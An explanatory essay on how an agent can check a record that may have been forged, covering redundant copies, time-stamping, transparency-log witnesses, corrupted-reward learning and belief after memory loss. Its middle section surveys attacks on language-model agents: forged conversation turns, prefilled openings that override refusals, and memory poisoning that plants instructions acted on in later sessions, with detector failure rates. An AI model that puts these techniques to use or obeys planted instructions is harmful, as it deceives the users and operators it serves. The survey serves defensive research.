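An agent with no protected storage can still keep copies of its record in several places, or leave evidence of it with other people, and compare them later. A forger then has to alter several sources instead of one. This helps less if whatever can alter one source can also alter the others.

In Orseau and Ring's model, extra copies inside the agent's memory are useless because the environment can change ten copies as easily as one. Copies have to be stored somewhere a forger would have trouble reaching.

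### Majority voting among copies

Suppose the robot keeps three copies of its entry for day 1, and that each has a probability of 0.1 of being false by the time the robot reads it, independently of the others. The robot believes whatever at least two copies agree on. In the worst case, all false copies contain the same false version, so the majority is wrong whenever two or three copies are false:

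3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The robot is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% for a single copy. But if one event has a 10% chance of altering all three copies at once, the majority is also wrong in 10% of cases, which is no better than keeping a single copy.

Most real storage lies between these extremes. In the middle column of the table, each copy has a 10% risk of being altered. A shared event that alters every copy has a probability of 1%, and independent accidents account for the rest of the risk.

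| Copies | Wrong majority, independent alterations | Wrong majority, 1% shared event | Wrong majority, all altered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 10% |

The middle column never falls below 1%, however many copies the robot adds. Voting can increase the risk of error if each copy is more likely to be false than true. If each copy has a 60% chance of being false, the majority of three copies is wrong in about 65% of cases.

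A forger chooses which copies to alter, so the number of copies the forger can reach matters more than the odds of a random error. With 2f + 1 copies, the majority is right as long as at most f are false, because the other f + 1 still agree. If f + 1 copies contain the same false version, the majority is wrong.

Detecting a forgery requires fewer intact copies than correcting it, since even one intact copy will differ from the altered ones. With five copies, the robot can recover the original entry if up to two have been altered, and can detect tampering with up to four. A hash tree can reveal that an entry was altered but can't recover the original.

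### Whether the copies are independent

Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, examined why archives lose data despite keeping copies. They found that adding copies does not help much unless the copies are also made more independent. They cite a six-month study of 368 disk drives at the University of California, Berkeley, in which faults were significantly correlated and a single power cut caused 22% of all machine restarts. They also describe a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across the river took over correctly, but eventually could not continue because staff were unable to reach it through the chaos in the streets.

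Different software does not guarantee independence either. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently, which would make a majority vote among them reliable. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program from the same requirements, and ran a million tests on each program. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for engineers, recounts that many of the programs failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for the problem they had set. A robot that keeps its record in three formats, using three programs, may likewise have the same mistake in all three.

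The time between comparisons also matters, because damage to a copy often goes unnoticed until someone reads it. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of alteration every month. If the robot compares them monthly and repairs any copy that disagrees, the chance of a wrong majority at some point in a year is about 0.36%. If it waits until the end of the year, the chance is about 3.6%. Repairs can also do harm, because when the majority is wrong, the robot will overwrite the one correct copy.

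The robot can also compare its record with traces that are not copies of that record, such as its footprints. But if it relies on the footprints instead of storing its route, it has no record to compare them with. The agents in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* similarly use their surroundings as memory.

### Leaving a fingerprint with other people

An agent can give outsiders a short hash of its record, which is enough for a later comparison and keeps the contents private. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) developed this idea as a replacement for the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering visible. In the paper's basic scheme, a client sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service, which adds the date, signs the result and sends it back. However, a dishonest service could sign a false date.

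Their first solution links the certificates together. Each certificate includes details of the one before it, and the service tells each client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, which must contain the first client's hash. They can continue along the chain for as long as they like. To backdate a document, the service would have to fit the document's hash into certificates that other people already hold, which would take a hash collision. The service could still invent a false chain longer than anyone would check.

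The second solution needs no central service. The client feeds the document's hash into a public pseudorandom generator, whose output names k other clients, and these clients sign the hash and the time. To obtain a false date, a forger needs a document whose hash happens to name k people willing to cheat. If a fraction ε of all clients would do so, this takes an average of

ε^(−k) attempts

The forger here needs the help of every client named and has no control over which clients are chosen. If half the clients are dishonest and k, the number named, is 40, the forger needs about a trillion attempts. Even if 90% are dishonest, k = 263 gives the same protection, whereas a majority vote among copies would fail with that many false ones.

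Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. Photographs from 2018 show Haber with the latest hash circled in the *New York Times*. To replace that hash, a forger would have to alter every copy of the newspaper that someone might consult.

A time stamp is evidence that a document existed by a certain date. Haber and Stornetta point out that it can also help show whether someone has tampered with the document, provided that nobody had the knowledge or motive to do so until long after its creation. They call such documents "tamper-unpredictable". If someone finds a reason on day 30 to alter the robot's entry for day 1, a fingerprint taken on day 1 will expose the change. But it won't expose a false entry that the environment put in the record before the robot took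 the fingerprint.

### Append-only logs

Separate time stamps are awkward for a record that grows every day. An append-only log lets outsiders check that the operator has only added new entries at the end. One example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify that the operator arranges the entries in a hash tree and publishes the tree's signed root, which serves as a fingerprint of the whole log.

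Suppose the robot's record is in such a log, and an outside witness has kept the root k of the first four entries. After seven entries, the operator publishes a new root R and sends the witness one more hash, l, which covers entries 5 to 7. The witness checks that

R = H(k, l)

If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the first four entries would have a different hash, k′, and the new root could pass the check only if the operator had found a collision. Such a proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for n entries, or 21 for a million entries. The witness does not have to read or store the entries.

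The proof shows that nobody changed the first four entries after the witness received k, but not that they were true when written. Laurie and colleagues say that the logs do not stop improper certificates from being issued, but do let the people affected notice them. The owner of a website can recognise a certificate that nobody there requested, but the robot may have no knowledge of what it saw on day 1 apart from the entry itself.

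A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of the log, only ever adding to each, and show one to the witness and the other to the robot. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not rule this out, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Filippo Valsorda notes that newer transparency logs protect better against such split views.

The usual protection is to have several witnesses sign each root. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the roots it has already signed. A log's reader requires signatures from at least N of M known witnesses. If two contradictory roots both have N signatures, at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would not do.

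With 15 witnesses and N = 8, one dishonest witness may be enough for a split view. If N is raised to 12, the operator needs nine dishonest witnesses, but the log stops if four witnesses are unavailable.

This calculation assumes that everyone relies on the same group of witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, one such log system, points out that if two parties trust entirely separate groups, the operator can show each group a different tree and nobody will notice. Another discussion on the list concerns a root signed by only one witness. That root might be the first the witness has ever signed, so the signature is no evidence about the log's earlier history, although the witness will notice if the operator later tries to erase an entry.

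Witnesses, like copies, may share a cause of failure. Transparency.dev counted 15 of its ArmoredWitness devices held by trusted custodians. All use the same design, and one team, TrustFabric, is behind the network. Transparency.dev itself wants more independent organisations to run witnesses.

### Counting witnesses correctly

Someone also has to choose the witnesses. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a system in which an authority publishes the list of witnesses for its own statements. If a forger could write that list, the forger might control every witness on it.

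In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur showed how hard it is to rule out one machine posing as several witnesses when the witnesses are known only through their messages. The robot could send each of ten supposed witnesses a difficult computing puzzle at the same moment, assuming that one machine could not solve all ten in time. But a machine with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten witnesses. If the puzzles go out at different times, one ordinary machine can solve them in turn and pass as any number of witnesses.

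Even when accepted witnesses vouch for new ones, a large enough group of dishonest witnesses can vouch for an unlimited number of invented ones. Douceur concludes that a large network without a trusted authority to confirm identities cannot realistically meet the conditions for preventing this.

### A parallel result about corrupted rewards

The voting rule for copies has a close counterpart in research on agents that learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones. In its model, an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than it would have if it had known the environment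 and followed the best policy.

Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for every policy π

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The mirror environment's corruption function reverses this change before applying the original corruption, so the agent observes the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. The same reasoning applies to two pasts that leave an agent with the same memory state.

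Everitt and colleagues prove that even when the number of corrupt states is limited, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can do almost as badly as possible. In their construction with ten risky states, its average regret per step approaches 0.9. This happens because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict a corrupt state that appears to offer a high reward.

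They therefore consider agents that can learn about one state's reward from another state. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The possible environments form a countable class with the same finite sets of states and actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, with a single limit on the expected time that holds for the whole class.
- In each state s, the agent receives information about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, or a blank if s gives no information about s′.
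- Some states may be safe, meaning that all the information the agent receives there is correct or blank.
- At most q of the other states are corrupt. In the rest, all the information is correct or blank.
- The agent can observe the reward of every state s′ either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states.

Under these assumptions, an agent following some exploration policy can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected number of steps. For each state, the agent either uses the information from a safe state or takes a majority vote among more than 2q observations, of which at most q can be wrong. Everitt and colleagues also prove that the average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero.

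In one example, there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and rewards are 0 or 1. From each state, the agent observes that the first state has reward 0 and the second has reward 1. Both states would have to be corrupt for this to be wrong, so the agent knows it is right. If each state had given information only about itself, the true rewards could also have been (0, 0) or (1, 1). Two observations of each reward are enough here because they agree. If they disagreed, the agent would need a third to be sure which was right, just as it needs three copies of a record to correct a false one.

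The theorem is about rewards. Its safe state resembles trusted memory, and its other states resemble places where the agent might keep copies. But the agent in the theorem always knows which state it is in and can correctly remember its earlier observations when it counts the votes, and the corruption doesn't change over time. Everitt and colleagues list as open questions what happens when the agent gets a false signal about its current state and when the corruption changes. An environment that can rewrite memories may cause both problems, and can also alter the votes after the agent has collected them.

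### What the agent still has to remember

An agent that relies on copies has to know where they are and what they contain. Baker and colleagues describe a company that closed a research laboratory and had the lab's projects copied to tape. By the time other researchers wanted the data, nobody could tell what was on which tape, and there was too much to index again. If a forger changes an agent's note of where it keeps its copies, the agent may find three matching copies that the forger made.

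To check a witness's signature, the robot also needs the witness's public key. A forger who can replace the stored keys can sign on behalf of every witness. In Orseau and Ring's model the environment cannot alter the agent's code, so a designer could store the keys in the code. But the code would then be a small trusted memory, which the agent was supposed to lack. It also could not hold anything the robot learned later, such as the news that one company had bought several of the witnesses. The robot learns most of its evidence that the witnesses are independent in this way, and stores it in the record it is trying to check.

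Witnesses also depend on their own memories. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires a witness to compare each new root with the latest one it signed for that log, and to save the new root before replying. If someone restores an older version of the witness's storage, the witness may follow the protocol correctly and still sign a history that contradicts one it has already signed. To prevent this, the witness needs trusted memory or witnesses of its own.

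Finally, the robot has to perceive the answer correctly. It may read the right newspaper through a camera that someone has tampered with. Even if it can verify signatures, an environment that controls its whole memory can restore an old record along with the genuine signed reply that once confirmed it. A date in the signature would reveal this only if the robot knew today's date. It could ask another witness for the date, but that answer would pass through the same senses and memory. If the robot doubts every trace of the past, further comparisons can't help.

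## How language-model agents fare when their records are altered

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, based on the text before it. An agent built on one can also use tools, for example to read email or search the web. Such an agent has two records of its past. One is the text of the current conversation, including the model's own earlier replies. The other is a long-term store of notes and summaries, which the agent saves during or after one conversation and reads in later ones.

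Other people can change both an agent's conversation history and its stored memory. A developer can often write words into the model's side of a conversation, and the model then reads them as its own. Anyone whose web page, document or email the agent reads may be able to influence what it stores.

The experiments show how often particular systems notice particular changes. They neither confirm nor refute Orseau and Ring's theorems, which concern universal agents. Language-model agents are far weaker and choose their words partly at random, so a better reasoner might have caught a forgery that one of them missed. Catching a forgery does not contradict the theorems, because they establish only that some forgeries are undetectable.

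### Inserted words and planted intentions

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To find a pattern that represents bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations for the original sentence, which came before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 was then more likely to say it had intended the word, and it made up reasons for having thought of bread.

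Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It depended on adding the pattern for the inserted word, not an unrelated one. Adding the right pattern after the inserted word did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with a stored trace of what it was about to output.

This resembles the recomputation check, with the inserted word as the recorded action. Changing only the word causes a mismatch, but the forgery passes if someone also changes the evidence that the check relies on. However, the robot in the earlier examples recomputes its choice from its observations, while the model seems to use a saved result. An agent that recomputed its answer from the original sentence might have caught this forgery, because nobody had changed the sentence.

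In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that someone might plant a thought in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials. None of the released models falsely reported a planted concept in 100 trials without one.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar weakness in Llama-3.1-70B. For example, they asked it to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone else had written those words. In five subject areas where it reliably detected short insertions, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone else had written the start of its answer.

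Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored results of the model's processing of the question with those from a question about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. They could also cause false alarms. When the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in stored results for a different topic could make it deny writing an answer it had written. This worked in all eight areas they tried, although in some it depended on when they made the swap. A swap made after the model had finished its answer could still change what it reported, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it is about to report.

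In the same experiments, models showed another sign of recognizing their own text. They were three to four times less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing other text. This is a little like the likelihood test, since a model tends to write words to which it assigns high probability. But the internal activity that tracked surprise did not affect the model's explicit verdict, so the model seems not to use this evidence when asked whether it wrote the text.

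### Altered text without altered activations

Someone who edits a conversation usually changes only the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such changes. They used questions with no right answer, such as a choice between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. In the main test, the inserted text favoured the opposite choice.

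When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the altered records, depending on where the change was, and none of the unaltered ones. With the most effective prompting, it caught 95% of changes to its reasoning. Warning models in advance that someone might insert text also improved detection but caused more false alarms.

A model may also return to its usual choice without reporting that anything is wrong. Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases with a forged earlier reply. In another 4%, it reported the forgery but still followed the forged choice.

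Models rarely point out on their own that a conversation has been altered. Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations in which someone had replaced one of the assistant's replies, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever commented on the replacement without prompting.

The models relied heavily on style and formatting. In one test, Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue the hidden tags that software had left in another model's messages. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. Detection also fell when the inserted text imitated the model's own replies, as expected from the earlier result about a forger who can sample from the agent's policy. Relying on such clues can also produce false alarms. In records of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

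Open models did worse at noticing changes to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning records of four open models and told the models that changes were possible. Accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50% expected by chance. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three sets of questions were not significantly better than chance. Without a warning, the models performed at chance.

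Napa and colleagues also found that the models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. This suggests that they were looking for oddities in the text, as any careful reader could, rather than using knowledge of their own policy. When told that someone had inserted a step, they located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions if the step was irrelevant to the problem. They located a deleted or reworded step less than 10% of the time.

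Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open models on harmful requests where an opening inserted into the model's reply changed whether it refused. On average, the models still said they had meant the reply in 25.3% of these cases. Qwen3-14B was the best at telling altered replies from unaltered ones. It said it had meant 12.7% of its altered replies and about 87% of its unaltered ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters could barely tell the two apart, if at all.

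The wording of the question affected the answers. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, instead of whether the model had meant it, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, even when someone had.

When models disowned a reply, they mostly explained that it broke their safety rules. Suppressing the internal activity associated with refusal removed nearly all of the difference between altered and unaltered replies. The models seem to reason partly from their own policy, concluding that they would have refused such a request. This reasoning can reveal only changes that conflict with the policy, and a model has no such rule about most of what it writes. Training improved answers to the question about intention, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, and the training made most of the models more vulnerable to inserted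 openings.

### False entries in long-term memory

A false entry in long-term memory affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent stores it, later retrieves it and acts on it. Many attempts fail at one of these stages. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that in the 2025 tests of the MINJA attack, more than 95% of attempts got false entries into memory, and more than 70% changed the agent's output on most data sets. However, those tests mostly used idealised conditions.

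Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested two personal assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases involving email, calendars, files, web pages and other everyday material. Both ran on the same language model. The researchers placed false content in the material, checked whether the agent stored it, then started a new session with a related request.

OpenClaw stored the false content in 34% of cases, and 17% of the stored entries influenced the later session. For HERMES, the figures were 67% and 65%. If each type of false content counts equally, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES changed what the agent did later. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to memory design. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it.

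That experiment had a single follow-up session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents for longer, through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each agent encountered one false instruction, usually in its first task, and then continued with ordinary work. The table shows how often agents running GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems carried out the instruction in later tasks of the same kind. "Refined" means that another model had reworded the instruction over several rounds to make it more effective.

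| Memory system | Sequences affected, original wording | Later tasks affected, original wording | Sequences affected, refined wording | Later tasks affected, refined wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 21% | 71% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 8% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 17% | 15% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 8% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 39% | 20% | 67% | 30% |

With the original wording, the agents acted on the instruction in at most about a quarter of the tasks in which they retrieved it. Storage was seldom the obstacle, since four of the systems stored some version of the instruction in at least about 98% of sequences. Their retrieval rates varied much more, from 33% of later tasks for Graphiti to 90% for A-MEM.

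The effect could last for dozens of sessions. Yang and colleagues also ran sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed the four kinds of task. For four of the memory systems, a smaller share of tasks was affected after 30 sessions than in the first ten. For Letta, which always keeps part of its memory in the model's context, the share stayed at around 15%.

A fuller memory reduced the effect. When the agents began with a history of about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta. However, 45% of the sequences with Memora still contained at least one affected task.

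The false content also spread. After acting on it, an agent might save a new note about what it had done, or merge the instruction into an older note. With A-MEM and the original wording, in about 40% of the later tasks where the agent retrieved false content, at least some of it came from such entries. The agent had written these notes itself, and the actions they described had happened.

Dash and colleagues also list incidents involving products: Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI agents. In the Bedrock case, the security group Unit 42 reported in October 2025 that instructions hidden in outside content could enter an agent's long-term memory and influence the agent later. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described people manipulating the memories of AI assistants for profit, which they called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". These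 cases show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but not how common it is.

### Screening entries by their content

One defence is to inspect text before the agent stores it. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed to find instructions hidden in outside content. The last column of the table shows the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so a detector at 100% is no better than chance.

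| Detector | False content caught | Harmless content flagged | Misses plus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 62.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 92.7% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 130.3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as the detector, did best, but it caught only 43% of content that looked like ordinary facts or past experiences, compared with 84% of content with obvious signs such as explicit commands. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand contained false content, PromptArmor would raise about 15 false alarms for every real detection.

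Plain false statements are even harder to screen out. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screening defence rejected none of 360 false memories. A false statement may contain nothing suspicious, and telling it from a true one usually requires information from another source.

*MEMSAD* (2026) reports that screening an entry when the agent stores it takes about 2 milliseconds. Checking entries when the agent retrieves them instead adds time to every request, and the added time grows with the number of entries retrieved.

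In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of defences when nobody is attacking. A detector based on a language model blocked 9 of 2,250 harmless conversation turns, or 0.4%, and added 1.5% to the amount of text processed. A second defence, which judged memories as the agent retrieved them, rejected 2.2% of them and added 3% to the text processed. For 14.9% of questions, it withheld at least one memory. A blind review of 50 rejections found that the content justified only two.

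Despite this, Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy. The second defence changed accuracy by +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8, so a small loss is still possible. Using all the study's four defences together increased the amount of text processed by 4.5%.

### Comparing entries and recording their origin

An agent can also check its memories against one another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025. A-MemGuard retrieves related memories, compares the reasoning each one leads to, and treats disagreement as a warning. It also stores lessons from the attacks it detects. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), A-MemGuard stopped more than 95% of attacks and reduced the system's throughput by about 15%.

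A-MemGuard shares the weakness of majority voting among copies. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it works against attacks that add few entries but fails when consistent false entries become the majority. A-MemGuard also has nothing to compare an entry with if no other entry covers the same subject.

The same paper proposes a defence called SENTINEL, which labels entries by origin and looks for signs of forged reasoning. Origin labels can help when the content looks normal, because an agent can give less weight to a claim from an unknown web page than to one from its user. In Bhowmik's tests without attacks, a check of this kind never rejected anything and added no text to process. This is a good result, but it does not show that the check would catch an attack.

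It is difficult to decide how much weight to give a memory's origin. *Utility Under Attack* examined a rule that scores each memory by its relevance and adds a bonus if the source is trusted. It concluded that no setting of the bonus worked for the memories in its tests. An untrusted memory could never outrank a moderately relevant trusted one, so the agent would also lose useful information from untrusted sources.

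Summaries are a further problem because the agent writes them itself. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a summary of false material is still a genuine summary, and its content may not differ from that of a harmless one. The proposed system therefore arranges the records in a hash tree, signs each entry's trust label and links each summary to the entries it came from. An agent can then trace a note back to an untrusted web page even after several rounds of summarising.

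Even a complete record of where memories came from would not expose every misleading one. *MemForm* (2026) studies changes to both the content of memories and how they form, including which experiences an agent keeps, the order in which it combines them, and the circumstances in which it treats them as relevant. If an agent has kept records of only the three days when the left lamp was lit, each entry may be true and have a valid label, but the agent will still overestimate how often the lamp is lit.

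## How far to believe a record that passes every check

An agent whose record passes every check it can run must still decide how strongly to believe that record. It can use probability theory to work this out if it can estimate how common forgery is and what a forged record would look like.

### How much a passed check should raise confidence

Write T for the hypothesis that a record is true, F for the hypothesis that it is forged, and e for whatever the agent has found out about it. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

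P(T | e) / P(F | e) = [ P(T) / P(F) ] × [ P(e | T) / P(e | F) ]

The first fraction on the right gives the odds before the agent examined the record, and the second is the likelihood ratio for the finding. If forgers have tampered with 1% of records, the odds start at 99 to 1.

A true record normally passes the recomputation check, so a pass divides the odds that the record is true by the share of forgeries that also pass. The table shows the result for a record with 20 binary actions.

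| How the forger fills in the actions | Forgeries that pass | Odds that a record is true after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each | about one in a million | 104 million to 1 |
| Predicts each with 90% accuracy | 12% | 814 to 1 |
| Predicts each with 99% accuracy | 82% | 121 to 1 |
| Copies the agent's real actions | all | 99 to 1 |

In the last row, the likelihood ratio is 1, so passing the check should not make the agent any more confident. Repeating a check doesn't help, because a forgery that passed once will pass again. Different checks may also miss the same forgeries. Passing ten checks that each stop 90% of forgeries would multiply the odds that the record is genuine by ten billion if the checks worked independently, but only by ten if they all miss the same forgeries.

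A few very capable forgers are enough to limit the agent's confidence. Suppose one record in 100 is forged, and one forgery in ten comes from someone who can pass any check. However many checks the agent adds, at least 10% of forgeries will pass, so the odds that a passing record is genuine can't rise above 990 to 1.

### Using the content of the record

The content of a record can be evidence of forgery even if the record passes every check. Suppose the robot finds an entry in which its owner tells it to give the house key to the next visitor. This message appears in 0.1% of true records and 50% of forged ones. With tampering in 1% of records, the odds that this one is true are

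99 × 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.198

A record that contains the message has about a 17% chance of being true. Out of 100,000 records, 99,000 are true and 99 of those contain the message, while 1,000 are forged and 500 of those contain it. So only 99 of the 599 records with the message are true.

A forger can make the message more believable by using it less often:

| Forged records with the message | Probability that a record with the message is true |
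|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

If the robot obeys the message only when it is at least 90% sure that the record is true, the forger can use the message in at most about 1.1% of forgeries before the robot stops obeying it. This limit holds only if the robot knows how often the forger uses the message. If the robot assumes the message appears in 0.1% of forgeries when it really appears in 50%, it will be 99% confident in a record that has only a 17% chance of being true.

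A forged record may still be right on a particular point. Suppose the same record lists the lamp as lit on day 1, the lamp is lit on half of all days, and forgers write lamp entries without regard to the facts. The probability that the lamp was lit is then 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 58%.

### Two roads to Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) describes a case in which a true memory is no evidence. Two roads lead to Shangri-La, one by the mountains and one by the sea. Its guardians toss a fair coin and send the traveller by the mountains if it's heads and by the sea if it's tails. Mountain travellers keep their memories. When sea travellers arrive, the guardians replace their memory of the journey with a memory of the mountain road. Every traveller knows all this from the start.

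Suppose the coin lands heads. On the road, the traveller sees the mountains and is certain of the route. The traveller then arrives with a true memory that nobody has touched. Even so, according to Arntzenius, the traveller's confidence in having come by the mountains should fall to one half, because the same memory would be there either way:

P(heads | mountain memory) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

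If the guardians sometimes failed, so that one sea traveller in five kept the real memory, the second term in the denominator would be 0.5 × 0.8, and the probability of heads would change to about 56%.

In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) adds a second observer. A traveller named Hugh takes the mountain road with a camera hidden in his glasses, and Laurie watches the pictures on a distant screen. That night Laurie can be certain that Hugh came by the mountains, but Hugh apparently can't, even though they saw the same things and nobody has altered either memory. If Hugh had gone by the sea, Laurie would now remember the sea, while Hugh would still remember mountains.

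There is also an argument from accuracy for one half. Since the traveller's memory state on arrival is the same after heads and tails, any rule gives the same confidence in heads, c, in both cases. If the penalty for error is the square of the distance from the truth, the expected penalty is

0.5 × (1 − c)² + 0.5 × c²

The expected penalty is lowest at c = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A traveller who stays certain has an expected penalty of 0.5. But someone who knows the coin landed heads could object that certainty would have been perfectly accurate for this traveller. Much of the disagreement about Shangri-La depends on whether one is judging the traveller's rule or belief.

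### Conditionalisation and Reflection

The usual rule for changing one's beliefs is conditionalisation. When someone learns E and nothing more, their new confidence in H should equal their old confidence in H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

AIXI updates its beliefs in this way when it discards programs that disagree with its record. An agent that follows this rule can never lose a certainty, because if P₀(H) is 1, then P₀(H | E) is also 1 for any E with nonzero probability.

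The mountain traveller is certain of the route while on the road but should be only 50% confident of it on arrival, so conditionalisation fails. The philosopher Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* points out that the same problem arises with a confidence of 99%, which conditionalisation would also preserve because the traveller learns nothing new about the route on arrival. Richard Jeffrey's more flexible version of the rule allows people to learn from evidence without becoming certain of it, but a review of Michael Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties* notes that it still gives no way to lose a certainty.

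The case also conflicts with the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to this principle, people should defer to the beliefs they expect to have later:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n

Before the coin toss, the traveller gives heads a probability of one half and expects to do the same on arrival, so there is no conflict. On the mountain road, the traveller still expects to give heads a probability of one half on arrival. Reflection therefore requires the traveller to be unsure of the route even while seeing the mountains.

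William Talbott had raised a similar problem in *Two Principles of Bayesian Epistemology* (1991), with an example of ordinary forgetting. Someone eating spaghetti for dinner is certain of it, but a year later they will have forgotten that evening. If they eat spaghetti one night in ten, their confidence that they had it on that date should then be about 10%. Conditionalisation would require them to stay certain for ever, and Reflection would require them to be only 10% confident while they are still eating.

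One could explain Talbott's case by the limits of human memory. Shangri-La is harder to explain this way, because the mountain traveller's memory works perfectly. The traveller's memory state depends on how the coin landed during the journey, but no longer does once the traveller reaches Shangri-La.

*Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2004) disputes Arntzenius's conclusions, and *Identity failure, functional forgetting and bogus stopping* (McCutcheon, 2012) also defends conditionalisation against him. One possible defence is that the rule applies only when someone learns something, not when they lose information. Hedden replies that the rule would then be incomplete, because a theory of rational belief should cover what the traveller ought to believe on arrival. Similarly, one can restrict Reflection to people who don't expect to lose evidence or become irrational. This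 removes the conflict on the mountain road but leaves open what the traveller should believe in Shangri-La.

### Can a bookmaker exploit the traveller?

The best-known argument for both principles is that anyone who violates them will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a bookmaker sells each mountain traveller a ticket for 95 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, then buys it back in Shangri-La for 55 cents. If the bookmaker does the same to sea travellers with tickets on tails, every traveller loses 40 cents.

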